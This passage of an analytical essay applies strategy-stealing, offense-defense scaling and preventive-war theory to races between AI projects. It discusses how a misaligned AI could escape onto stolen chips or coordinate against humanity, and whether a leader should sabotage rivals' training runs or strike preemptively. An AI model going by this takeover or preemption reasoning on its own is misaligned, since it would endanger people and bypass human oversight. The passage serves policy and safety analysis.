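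Christiano assumes, for the sake of argument, that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could also do, and gain about as much. If the unaligned AI can get rich by inventing things, so can people with aligned AIs. If people with aligned AIs hold 90 percent of the world's resources and use them as well as their rivals do, they should keep about 90 percent of the influence. A careless follower's AI with 1 percent of the resources would then be only a nuisance, even if it were as capable as any other. Christiano lists many ways this assumption could fail.

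*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* sorts his exceptions and finds that many arise because some goals are easier to pursue than others. Developers can more easily build an AI that pursues a goal they can check, such as profit, than one that pursues what is good for people in the long run. Institutions are also easier to build around goals that can be checked, and groups coordinate more easily around simple goals. Some values can be pursued only if people stay alive to work out over time what they want to do with their resources. An AI with a fixed goal doesn't need living people, so a pandemic would hurt only the side that does.

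Threats are another exception, because Jessica Taylor's version of the argument applies only to zero-sum games, in which one side's loss is the other's gain. If an AI threatens to destroy something valuable, both sides can lose.

These exceptions cover much of what a leader would fear. A group can protect its share of the world's wealth by copying a rival's strategy for making money, but copying a biological attack doesn't protect anyone from it. The assumption is about influence, and a group with 90 percent of the influence can still be vulnerable to a single lethal attack.

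Wei Dai, commenting on the essay, doubted that an aligned AI could copy a rival's strategies, because people may not understand a subtle plan, and an AI that defers to them will repeat their mistakes, which an unaligned rival can exploit. Christiano replied that he had a broader kind of deference in mind. Users could ask an AI to gain influence for them and leave them in control of it, without understanding which resources are worth having. Dai thought Christiano might be using a narrow idea of people's preferences when arguing that such an AI was safe and a broad one when arguing that it could compete.

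They did not resolve this, which is another case of the problem of distrust. The more freely an AI can act, the better it can compete, but the worse the result if its developers were wrong about its alignment. Christiano added during the discussion that people might also hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

Dai added that if the assumption were false, or too hard to make true, it might make more sense to seek an advantage large enough to take over the world and prevent unaligned AIs, or to get the world's governments to coordinate on preventing them. For a leading project, that would mean using its lead for preemption or for a treaty.

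### How scale changes the balance

Better AI lets both attackers and defenders do more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that in several kinds of conflict, when both sides increase their efforts together, the increase helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because invaders can go around it, so extending it along the whole border doubles the cost but makes the wall far more than twice as useful.

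Their main example for computing is the search for software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*. Each side's finds are random and independent of the other's. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so on average it has

*A* × (1 − *D*/*N*)

usable flaws, where neither *A* nor *D* can exceed *N*. The table applies this formula to a program with 100 flaws and also varies how hard the defender works relative to the attacker.

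| Flaws the attacker finds | Defender makes a quarter of the attacker's effort | Equal effort | Four times the effort | Nine times the effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| 25 | 23 | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 44 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both sides work equally hard, the attacker has the most usable flaws, 25, when each side has found half of all the flaws. After that, the defender has already found most of what the attacker discovers, and when each side has found everything, the attacker has no usable flaws left. A defender with more resources reaches that point sooner and limits the damage on the way. If the defender works four times as hard as the attacker, the attacker never has more than about six usable flaws.

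The model leaves out two factors that have opposite effects on whether defense holds at parity. The first is that both sides may find the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that highly optimized tools might overlap more in what they find than people do, which would help the defender. The overlap could be large if the follower is running a copy of the leader's AI model. In the extreme case, both sides find the flaws in the same order, and an attacker that works no harder than the defender finds no flaws that the defender hasn't also found.

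Finding a flaw doesn't fix it. By November 2026, Anthropic knew of patches for only about 12 percent of the open-source flaws it had reported. If a defender and an attacker both find the same 100 flaws and the defender repairs 12, the attacker can still use the other 88. Programmers also keep adding flaws, so defense will gain the advantage only if defenders can repair most flaws faster than new ones appear.

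The same pattern should hold in other conflicts that meet four conditions: a defender can hold any point it fully covers, it can cover every point if it has enough resources, it leaves gaps an attacker can use if it has fewer, and the attack succeeds through any gap but fails if every point holds. Missile defense probably fails the second condition because interceptors get in one another's way, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this plausible but far from certain.

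### When attack is easier but defenders have more

Even in missile defense, where growth helps the attacker, a defender with enough resources can stop nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard formula for an attack by *A* missiles against *D* interceptors:

hits = *Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

*P* is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile, and *Q* is the chance that a surviving missile hits its target. Suppose *P* is one half, *Q* is 1, and the attacker fires 1,000 missiles. With one interceptor per missile, 500 get through. With four per missile, about 63 do, and with ten, about one.

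But if both sides become a thousand times larger, ten interceptors per missile let nearly 1,000 of a million missiles through. The defender would need 20 per missile to get back to one hit. If interceptors and missiles cost the same, the defender's share of all spending would have to rise from 91 percent to 95 percent. Where a single hit would be catastrophic, the share the defender needs for safety keeps rising slowly as both sides grow.

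If it takes *c* units of defense to cancel one unit of attack, the defense holds when the aligned side has at least *c*/(1 + *c*) of the total.

| Units of defense needed per unit of attack | Share the aligned side needs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 100 | 99% |

Defenders could survive a tenfold advantage for attack if careful developers and governments had 91 percent of the relevant resources. The value of *c* will change with scale, as the examples of software flaws and missiles show.

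Computing power is the most important resource for AI. According to the chapter on unbridled competition in the Perry World House volume, other states will by default stay close behind America, limited mainly by their computing power for adapting and running AI systems. The leader could therefore keep a large advantage in computing power after losing its lead in capability. Huawei's expected output is tiny next to Nvidia's, though Chinese developers also use American chips. An AI that escaped onto stolen chips might have much less computing power than any state.

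In that case, the leader needs careful developers to keep enough of the computing power, even if the follower's AI eventually catches up. It can do much to ensure this by building data centers and restricting chip exports. Followers will try to increase their own share, so this advantage could also erode, though not necessarily at the same rate as the lead in AI capability.

The aligned side must also use its chips for defense. Suppose it has 90 percent of the world's computing power and uses a twentieth of that for defense, while the attacker uses its entire 10 percent for attack. The attacker is then using more than twice as much computing power as the defense, 10 percent of the world's total against 4.5 percent.

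A large share is dangerous if the leader wrongly believes its AI is aligned. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs wouldn't have to be smarter than people to win. They might come to outnumber people and control more resources, which could give them the advantage if they coordinated against humanity. If the leader's systems are misaligned, its 90 percent share strengthens the AIs that people would have to defend against.

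### Fearon on countermeasures

The political scientist James Fearon, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, expects countermeasures to frustrate even very advanced AI. He thinks a state that fears a rival's AI will work hard to counter it and has a great many ways to do so, even without advanced AI of its own. His main example is nuclear retaliation. Even with swarms of AI-directed drones, an attacker would find it dangerous to invade a country that could destroy some of the attacker's cities. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first is unlikely to give a state enough military advantage to justify an intense arms race or preemptive attack.

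This is a good argument against panic over a rival state, but it depends heavily on deterrence. The invader's drones might work perfectly, but the fear of losing its cities stops it. Deterrence may fail against a misaligned AI, which may not care about any city, or a terrorist group, which may leave no clue about where to retaliate. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten the world on their own. He expects advanced AI to make terrorism worse by giving individuals and small groups access to weapons of mass destruction.

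*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) bases its policy advice for the United States on a similar confidence in defense. It recommends making the American AI ecosystem more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes. The strategy doesn't try to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down. This would be sensible preparation for parity with a hostile state, but it gives less protection against an accident in that state's laboratory.

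### What the evidence suggests in each domain

Deaths in conflict show no clear long-run trend despite centuries of better weapons, which might suggest that defense keeps up with attack. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* finds this interesting but not very reassuring. Deaths don't measure how easy it is to attack, since people also hold back because they fear retaliation or have nothing to gain. The usual graph also uses a logarithmic scale, which makes large swings look small.

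Hacking is the only domain with much direct evidence from 2026. Attackers seem to have the edge for now, as they do in the simulation by Landolt and colleagues when both sides have Claude Mythos Preview. But the long-run case for defense is stronger than when Garfinkel and Dafoe wrote in 2019, when people could still consistently find flaws that automated tools missed. With models like Mythos Preview, defenders may be able to find most of the flaws in a well-maintained program. Firefox is probably much closer to the point where defense wins than a hospital with old equipment, though nobody has measured how close.

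Defense looks less likely to hold in biology. Rendall and colleagues cite warnings that AI could favor attackers by helping states or small groups invent new biological weapons. The chapter on unbridled competition predicts that models merely "good enough" to design a new pathogen will spread faster than effective safeguards. These are forecasts, and a designer still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. But a virus copies itself, so one successful release can cause harm that would otherwise take thousands of separate attacks. Extra computing power helps less against biological attacks than against hacking, because defenders mainly lack factories, trained staff and time.

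Air filters and respirators work without anyone having to identify the virus, so a more skilled virus designer gains little against them. This kind of defense could hold between equally capable rivals once nearly everybody has the equipment. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but in their terms the defender would be covering every point of attack.

The evidence on whether defense can hold against missiles and drones is still mostly theoretical. Each side's share of factories is likely to matter as much here as its share of chips, because an AI can design interceptors much faster than anyone can build them.

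Persuasion is the hardest domain to judge. Fearon, writing for Perry World House, expects AI to help small groups run more effective influence campaigns, which would spread distrust and make it harder for governments to act, including on AI. He says this is already happening and hardly requires AI. Strategy-stealing works badly here because an honest AI can't copy a dishonest one's lies. Defenders can produce more messages than the attacker, but this won't persuade people who have stopped believing any messages.

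An attacker can choose where to attack, so strong defenses in one domain don't make up for weak ones in another. If software became secure within two years but biological defenses took ten, a two-year lead would leave the world exposed to a designed virus for the eight years after the lead ended. During those years, somebody would have to keep either dangerous AI or the laboratory materials away from people who could make the virus.

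## The logic of preventive war and a lead that is running out

A leading AI project that doubts its defenses will be ready in time, or will hold against an equally capable rival, has a reason to act while it is still ahead. For centuries, states that expected to lose their superiority have had to choose whether to act first. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor's claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Political scientists have since worked out that whether a declining state would rather fight now than wait depends mostly on how far and how fast the balance of power will shift.

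### Why a bargain can fail

Because war is destructive, two states that agree on who would probably win should both do better by dividing what is at stake according to their strength than by fighting over it. One of Fearon's explanations for why they sometimes fight anyway is the commitment problem. When one state is rising, both sides would welcome a promise of restraint from it, but they know that nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is stronger.

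In this argument, the two states agree about the balance of power and fully understand each other's motives. The declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked. German leaders in 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

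Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), writes that the preventive motive is stronger when a state expects to decline quickly, to end up far weaker than its rival, and to face a war eventually, and when it thinks it could win one now at an acceptable cost. He treats the motive as one cause among several, and in a later essay, *Preventive War*, he writes that he can think of no war for which it would have been enough by itself.

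### When fighting now beats waiting

Powell (2006) gives a simple condition for war. Two sides repeatedly divide something valuable, such as territory, and either can start a war whose winner takes all of it from then on. Let *d* be the share that war destroys, and let Δ be the increase in the rising side's chance of winning if the declining side waits. If both sides care nearly as much about the future as about the present, the declining side prefers to fight when

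Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*.

The left side measures the shift in power. The right side is what the two rivals avoid losing by staying at peace, and that is all the rising one can offer the other in return for not attacking.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that war would destroy 20 percent of the stake and that the follower's chance of winning rises from 20 to 60 percent as it catches up. The rise in the follower's chance times the share of the stake that survives war is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. This is more than the 0.2 that war would destroy, so the leader fights. If the follower's chance rose only to 35 percent, the product would be 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12, and the leader would wait.

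This condition treats the shift as a single step. To compare a fast shift with a slow one, let *p* be the follower's chance of winning now, *p*′ its chance after catching up, and *n* the number of years it takes to catch up. Let δ be the present value of getting something a year from now, here 0.9. By fighting now, the leader expects

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) = 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64,

or 64 percent of the stake. If the leader waits, the most the follower can offer is the whole stake until it has caught up. After that, the follower will insist on what it could get by fighting, *p*′(1 − *d*), or 48 percent. Under Powell's assumptions, waiting is therefore worth at most

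1 − δⁿ*p*′(1 − *d*).

| Years for the follower's chance to rise from 20 to 60 percent | Waiting is worth at most | Fighting now is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 64% |
| 2 | 61% | 64% |
| 3 | 65% | 64% |
| 5 | 72% | 64% |

The same total shift leads to war if it takes two years, but the two sides can avoid war if it takes three.

A slow shift helps only because the leader values the good years before the follower catches up. If it cared equally about every future year, those few years would hardly count, and waiting would be worth about 52 percent however slow the shift was. Many writers on AI care a lot about the distant future, so a slow decline should reassure them less than it would a politician facing an election.

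The value of *d* matters even more. If war would destroy half the stake or more, no shift is large enough to satisfy Powell's condition, so a leader that expects nuclear retaliation might always prefer to wait. But if the leader thinks all future generations are at stake, even a terrible war may seem to destroy only 1 percent of the total, and a shift of just over one percentage point would justify fighting. Two people with identical forecasts of the war could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what is at stake.

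### What size and durability contribute

The size of a lead mostly determines the leader's chance of success now, and its durability determines how fast that chance falls. A leader with a small lead has little to gain by fighting. If the follower's chance of winning were already 50 percent and would rise to 60 percent within a year, fighting now would be worth 40 percent of the stake to the leader, while waiting would be worth up to 57 percent.

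Levy points out that a state with an enormous advantage over a weak but growing opponent faces no immediate threat, so it has less reason to act. The temptation to act is strongest when a state's lead is large but about to disappear.

A rapid shift also leaves less time for alternatives to preventive war. Levy mentions building up arms, finding allies and making a deal with the rival. An AI leader could also secure its model weights or harden other people's software, but these take time too. Levy adds that states are less likely to fight over a shift they expect to be temporary. Britain expected Germany's gains in the mid-1930s to be temporary, and Levy considers that expectation critical to its choice of appeasement.

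The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that dominant states are most likely to start a major war when they expect a steep decline that they can't reverse. As Levy summarizes the theory, this danger is greater when there are only two great powers. When there are several, a declining state can find allies against its rival, and a state that exhausts itself fighting one rival is exposed to the others. An AI leader that attacked the second-best project might likewise let the third-best take the lead.

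Powell's model also assumes that the winner keeps everything forever. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The difficulty is clear in the case of a limited strike, because the target can rebuild. A strike that delays a follower by *R* extends the lead from L to L + *R*, and it prevents a period of exposure only if L + *R* is at least as long as the defense time, D. With a lead of six months and a defense time of two years, the strike would have to set the follower back by at least 18 months without prompting another project to move faster.

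### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States had the only atomic bombs for just over four years, from July 1945 until August 29, 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. American officials knew this lead would end but disagreed about when. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years, while several leading scientists expected it to take three to five. In July 1949, about eight weeks before the Soviet test, the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date.

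Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. In January 1946 Groves wrote that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic", they would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons before it became a threat. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war, if necessary, to make it accept international control of atomic energy. In 1948 Winston Churchill, then out of office, privately favored telling the Soviets to withdraw from eastern Germany or see their cities razed.

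The idea also spread among American planners. Gentile writes that leaders were often cryptic in advocating preventive war because it violated a powerful American ideal of never striking first. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) claims that no democracy has ever started a preventive war. Levy considers this claim too strong, but finds it plausible that democracies are more reluctant than other states to start one.

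The Truman administration first tried to negotiate. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, an international authority would have controlled atomic energy, and the United States would have given up its bombs once inspections were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. Each government asked the other to give up its main protection before receiving a reliable guarantee, and the talks failed.

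Force was a poor alternative. The United States had about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning much of Western Europe. According to Holloway, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff reported in May 1949 that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The United States therefore had an absolute lead in one technology but not a good chance of winning a war. Officials who trusted the CIA's estimate also thought they had several more years to improve their position.

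The argument continued after the monopoly ended, since the United States still had far more bombs. The historian Marc Trachtenberg's essay *A "Wasting Asset"* covers 1949 to 1954, and its title refers to this shrinking advantage. According to H-Diplo/ISSF, which published a roundtable on his work, he argues that the impulse toward preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars thought.

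In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb and a review of American strategy, as *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument* (1998) recounts. Paul Nitze, the State Department official who led the review, thought war "considerably" more likely than it had been the previous autumn, according to the chapter *NSC-68*. His team's report, also called NSC-68, rejected a surprise attack because it would be repugnant to many Americans and probably wouldn't make the Soviet Union surrender. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel cooperation for peace. The administration disowned his speech, and Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

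President Eisenhower considered the question again in 1953, for a slightly different reason. In a letter that Powell quotes, Eisenhower seems to assume that the United States could deter the Soviet Union, but he worried about having to stay ahead indefinitely. He wrote that the cost could "drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". Powell treats this as a separate cause of war, in which a state attacks to escape the expense of guarding against its rival forever. Eisenhower's government also decided against preventive war in its policy of December 1954.

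The theory can explain this restraint, since the leaders who felt the motive didn't think they could win without unacceptable losses. This supports the theory only modestly, because a high enough guess at *d* would explain almost any decision not to fight. Those who had predicted a war under worse conditions were wrong, although the Cuban missile crisis nearly proved them right.

Europe in 1936 is the usual example on the other side. Levy mentions the common argument that Britain and France should have fought Germany then instead of waiting three years while it rearmed. Nobody knows what a war in 1936 or 1948 would have led to, so these cases can't show whether a leader should generally act early. The American nuclear monopoly does show how badly a government can misjudge the length of its lead. Less than two months before the first Soviet nuclear test, the CIA's best guess for its date was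 nearly four years too late.

### Where the theory fits AI badly

Preventive war theory is about two governments that want different things, but a leader that fears a misaligned AI may have no quarrel with the follower's government. The follower could keep a promise never to use its AI against anyone and still leave the leader in danger, because it may not know how to make the AI behave as its developers intend. A verified pledge to stop training would solve this problem, unlike better relations between the governments.

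The two governments also share an interest in keeping AI under human control. Rendall and colleagues write that a superintelligence that escaped human control might end up at the top of the international order. A follower that believed this was likely would have its own reasons to stop. Both governments would lose to a misaligned AI, whereas in a preventive war over territory the follower gains what the leader loses. There should therefore be more room for a bargain than Powell's model suggests.

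The obstacle may be disbelief. Fearon's other explanation for war is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. A leader would like its rivals to slow down even if their work were safe, so they have good reason to doubt its warnings. To prove the danger, the leader may have to show them how a powerful system works, which could help them build one. Fearon describes a similar difficulty in 1904, when Japan knew its forces were stronger than Russia believed but couldn't reveal how it planned to win without making victory less likely.

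Even if the follower were convinced of the danger, some of the commitment problem would remain, because a follower that stopped would have to trust the leader not to exploit its own AI afterward. Offering the follower access to that AI in return might not help the leader much, because AI is a source of power as well as a benefit. Powell's model covers concessions that shift power, such as strategic territory that makes the next demand harder to resist. If one concession increases the follower's chance of winning by more than *d*/(1 − *d*), the leader may prefer to fight rather than make it. With *d* at 20 percent, the threshold is 25 percentage points.

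Powell argues that even if two states can't divide a prize, they could draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances in a war, and avoid the damage of fighting. This answers a general version of the claim, sometimes made about superintelligence, that no bargain is possible because only one side can dominate. But the loser of the draw might not accept the result, and this problem would be severe if the loser expected to be powerless from then on.

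Another weakness is that Powell's model assumes both sides have the same knowledge of *p*, Δ and *d*, when nobody knows any of these for a conflict between AI projects. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already compromised its systems. Both sides might expect to win. Even published estimates of the lag for a single model, GLM-5.2, differ by a factor of two. In the example above, the difference between a two-year and a three-year shift reversed the decision, and a real leader's estimate could easily be off by the same proportion.

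A follower's rise may be easier to influence than a gradual shift in power caused by population or economic growth. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, discusses work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that the large, rapid shifts that lead to preventive war usually come from deliberate military investments, such as a nuclear program. A state can try to deter such an investment by threatening to strike if it goes ahead. This works only if the state can see the investment in time, and a large data center is much easier to see than what its owners are training in it.

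Eisenhower's worry about permanent vigilance applies fairly well to AI. A leader that expected to stay ahead might still have to monitor every large collection of chips for decades, and could come to see one decisive act as cheaper, or less of a threat to liberty, than endless surveillance. But destroying today's projects wouldn't erase the knowledge needed to start new ones, so the leader would probably have to keep monitoring anyway.

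### Two windows closing at once

In Powell's simplest model, one side's chance of winning rises exactly as much as the other's falls, so only one side can be in decline. But in an AI race, both sides might reasonably think they are in decline.

In the earlier example, the leader automates its research first, and its research lead grows to 20 months while its calendar lead stays at four. If an AI as capable as the leader's would be dangerous when misaligned, and the follower is careless, the leader has four months to stop the follower from building one. Meanwhile, the follower sees the leader pulling ahead and may conclude that it will soon be too weak to resist the leader's demands.

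The leader and the follower are both right that their chance to act is running out. The leader's chance shrinks as the follower nears the absolute threshold at which its own system becomes dangerous, regardless of the gap between them, while the follower's shrinks as that gap widens.

Levy describes how two states can each have a motive for preventive war, because at least one may have misjudged the trend or they may be measuring power differently. He suggests that before Pearl Harbor, Japan feared losing its regional dominance, while the United States feared that Japan's expansion would erode the American position in the world. Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that rising states won't start wars, because they gain by waiting. Yet Germany and Japan, which Monteiro and Debs class as weak and rising, both went to war. A follower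 in AI could behave the same way if it is rising toward a dangerous capability while falling further behind the leader.

The leader would find it hard to reassure such a follower. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two difficulties beyond the ordinary commitment problem. First, a penalty that would restrain the United States today might seem trivial to it once AI had made the country much richer and stronger. Second, even if its present leaders were sincere, others might replace them, or power might change what they wanted. They add, however, that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or expect to catch up eventually, and that a partial assurance might then be enough to keep it from attacking.

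The two windows become more dangerous if attacking first gives a large advantage. Let *f* be the amount by which going first raises a side's chance of winning, and suppose being attacked first lowers its chance by the same amount. Powell shows that peace breaks down between patient rivals when

2*f*(1 − *d*) > *d*.

If each side would win 65 percent of the time if it attacked first and 35 percent if the other side did, 2*f* is 0.3. With *d* at 20 percent, the left side is 0.24, so each side has reason to attack before the other does. Sabotage through computer networks depends heavily on surprise, so attacking first may well matter a great deal. The advantage of surprise would be smaller if each side kept backup systems that could survive an attack.

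Slowing down affects the two windows differently. If the leader pauses alone, the follower no longer falls behind, so it has less reason for a desperate act. But the follower is still approaching the dangerous threshold, and the leader's window keeps closing. If the leader speeds up, it gains a greater advantage but also makes the follower more fearful. A verified pause by both would keep both windows open, at least until growing stocks of chips made it too easy to cheat. It would also give the leader time to find out whether the follower's project is as careless as the leader fears.

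## What preemption requires and how long it stays possible

When a leading project is running out of time to stop its followers by force, its ability to do so depends on how fast AI is improving and how well the followers can retaliate.

### Takeoff length and the gap between projects

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compares the length of the takeoff with the usual gap between competing projects. If the takeoff lasts only days, almost any lead is decisive, because the leader finishes before its closest follower begins. If it lasts years, several projects go through it at the same time, so few leads are decisive.

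The table applies this comparison to the seven-week gap between OpenAI and Anthropic in April 2026 and to a six-month gap, which is about the distance between American and Chinese models. It shows how far the follower is through its own takeoff when the leader finishes, assuming both takeoffs last equally long.

| Length of takeoff | Follower seven weeks behind | Follower six months behind |
|---|---|---|
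| 2 weeks | Not begun | Not begun |
| 6 months | 73% through | Just beginning |
| 18 months | 91% through | 67% through |
| 3 years | 96% through | 83% through |

These percentages measure time rather than ability. If the amount of useful work an AI could do doubled every month, a follower seven weeks behind would have about a third of the leader's ability, and one six months behind would have a sixty-fourth, however long the takeoff lasted. So a slow takeoff doesn't rule out a large advantage if ability grows fast enough.

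Preemption also requires turning ability into power. *The Polarity Problem*, an essay on whether one AI system or several would end up in control, suggests, only as a first thought, that the first power-seeking system wins if it gains power quickly compared with the lag before the next one. Fearon, writing for Perry World House, gives a reason to think that gaining power could take time. Even if an AI had a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, somebody would still have to build the factories, and an army would have to learn to use the drones. Each stage involves thousands of small decisions by people who want different things.

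Let B be the time the leader needs to build and test its means of preemption, counted from the same starting point as L. The leader can use force only if B is shorter than L. In an invented example with a six-month lead, a hacking tool that takes two months to prepare leaves four months to use it, while a drone fleet that takes 18 months is ready a year too late. Short leads therefore favor sabotage through computer networks over any means that must be built in a factory.

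AI would have to increase a company's power more than a state's before the company could preempt its rivals. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, Christiano argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output if AI made it 10,000 times as productive. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. (A project that started with $100 billion would need only a hundredth of those increases to reach the same size.) He thought governments were more likely to confiscate such a company's assets than to let it take theirs. KatjaGrace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world with its first atomic bombs, no small group inside the bomb project could easily have done so.

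Stopping a rival's training run takes much less capability than dominating the world. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a leader that had widened its lead by automating its research could interfere with its adversaries' AI work while it built up economic, industrial and eventually military superiority. The leader could start interfering early, when it has good hackers but no new weapons. But a follower with backups could restart a sabotaged run within weeks, so the least demanding kind of preemption probably also delays the follower the least.

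### Overcoming nuclear retaliation

If the follower is in a nuclear-armed country, the leader has to consider how that country might retaliate. Patell and Guest write that a decisive strategic advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation to an acceptable level.

Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained to 80,000 Hours how a state might try to escape retaliation. It could find and destroy all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles. They think AI could help with each, but that none is likely to become reliable:

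- **Finding the weapons.** Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be a disaster. A rival can also add decoys that play recorded submarine noise.
- **Disabling the networks.** Some command bunkers are 700 meters underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if an attack has destroyed Britain. Hacking is the biggest uncertainty here, but an attacker can't test its malware on the real network without appearing to start a war.
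- **Shooting down the missiles.** Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

Fearon adds that a country facing a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its enemy's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. He also doubts that even a superintelligent AI could estimate the chance of success for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps and no rehearsal.

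Destroying a rival's entire nuclear arsenal is hard even for an attacker that is very likely to destroy any given weapon. Suppose the rival has 300 weapons and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, the attacker would need a 99.965 percent chance against each weapon.

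People disagree about whether the leader must destroy all of its rival's weapons. Winter-Levy says many academics think an attack has failed if it leaves a tenth of the enemy's weapons intact. American policy has long favored limiting the damage from retaliation, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader willing to accept terrible losses to stop a careless follower might act well before it could disarm that rival completely.

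A fast takeoff weakens the case for stable deterrence. Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress becomes a military advantage with how fast other states adapt. If the advantage comes faster, those states face a window of vulnerability. Rivals would notice if someone filled the ocean with sensors, but they might not notice software that finds their submarines in data the leader already collects. As a partial precedent, the American navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, though never good enough for a disarming strike.

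Others expect AI to overturn deterrence. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, claims that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* points out that weapons used to improve slowly enough for rivals to protect their ability to retaliate, but that America might leap years or even centuries ahead of them if it automated its military research. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) also warns that a large AI lead could undermine the threat of retaliation. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues instead that the advantages of moving first are smaller than they seem because opposing armies adapt.

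For a lead of a few months, the skeptics have the better argument. Even if AI advanced military design by decades, the leader would still have to build and deploy the new weapons and undersea sensors before the follower caught up. A surprise breakthrough in hacking is more plausible because hacking tools don't have to be manufactured, but Winter-Levy thinks disabling command networks would mainly give the attacker time for other attacks.

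Stopping an AI project is also different from conquering a country. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war and the side that cares more about the outcome has the advantage. A leader might be able to wreck one data center without serious retaliation if the follower's government saw the project as a commercial venture. If that government thought its survival depended on AI, it might risk a war over the same data center, and a somewhat longer lead wouldn't change that.

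### Whether an early lead compounds or erodes

A leader that is too weak to act now might hope to become strong enough later. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in AI grows into lasting economic dominance and when it fades. It models a leader and a follower that compete in AI capability, AI adoption across the economy, and computing infrastructure.

The lead can grow because better AI can speed up AI research, wider use can produce data for improving the models, and income from AI can pay for more chips. Diffusion and the difficulty of quickly shifting capital work against this feedback. If the feedback is strong enough, even a modest lead keeps growing; otherwise the follower catches up.

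The author ran the model with 4,000 combinations of assumptions and gives the results in a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. He counted a lead as decisive if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's and the gap was still widening. Between 40 and 60 percent of the runs met this standard, depending partly on how long the initial advantage lasted. Self-reinforcing progress in AI capability played a part in 96 percent of those runs. In 82 runs the leader reached lasting dominance without it, nearly always by reinvesting its income in chips.

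For a leader deciding about preemption, the timing matters more than the percentages, which depend on the model's assumptions. In cases where AI improved itself, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years, and the fastest cases took three. Where the leader relied on accumulation alone, the median was about 14.5 years. A careless follower six months behind would build its dangerous system long before the leader reached a hundredfold gap.

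Even a hundredfold gap might not be enough, because the model tracks income, not military power. Winter-Levy says that the United States and South Korea together already have a thousandfold economic advantage over North Korea, yet they can't make it give way on matters it cares about. Fearon writes that North Korea's nuclear forces keep it quite secure against invasion. An economic lead would be more useful for buying defenses or paying a follower to stop than for coercing one.

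### How many projects the leader would have to stop

At first the leader has only a few projects to worry about, because few developers can afford to build a system like its own. The number of such projects grows as the cost of reaching that level of ability falls.

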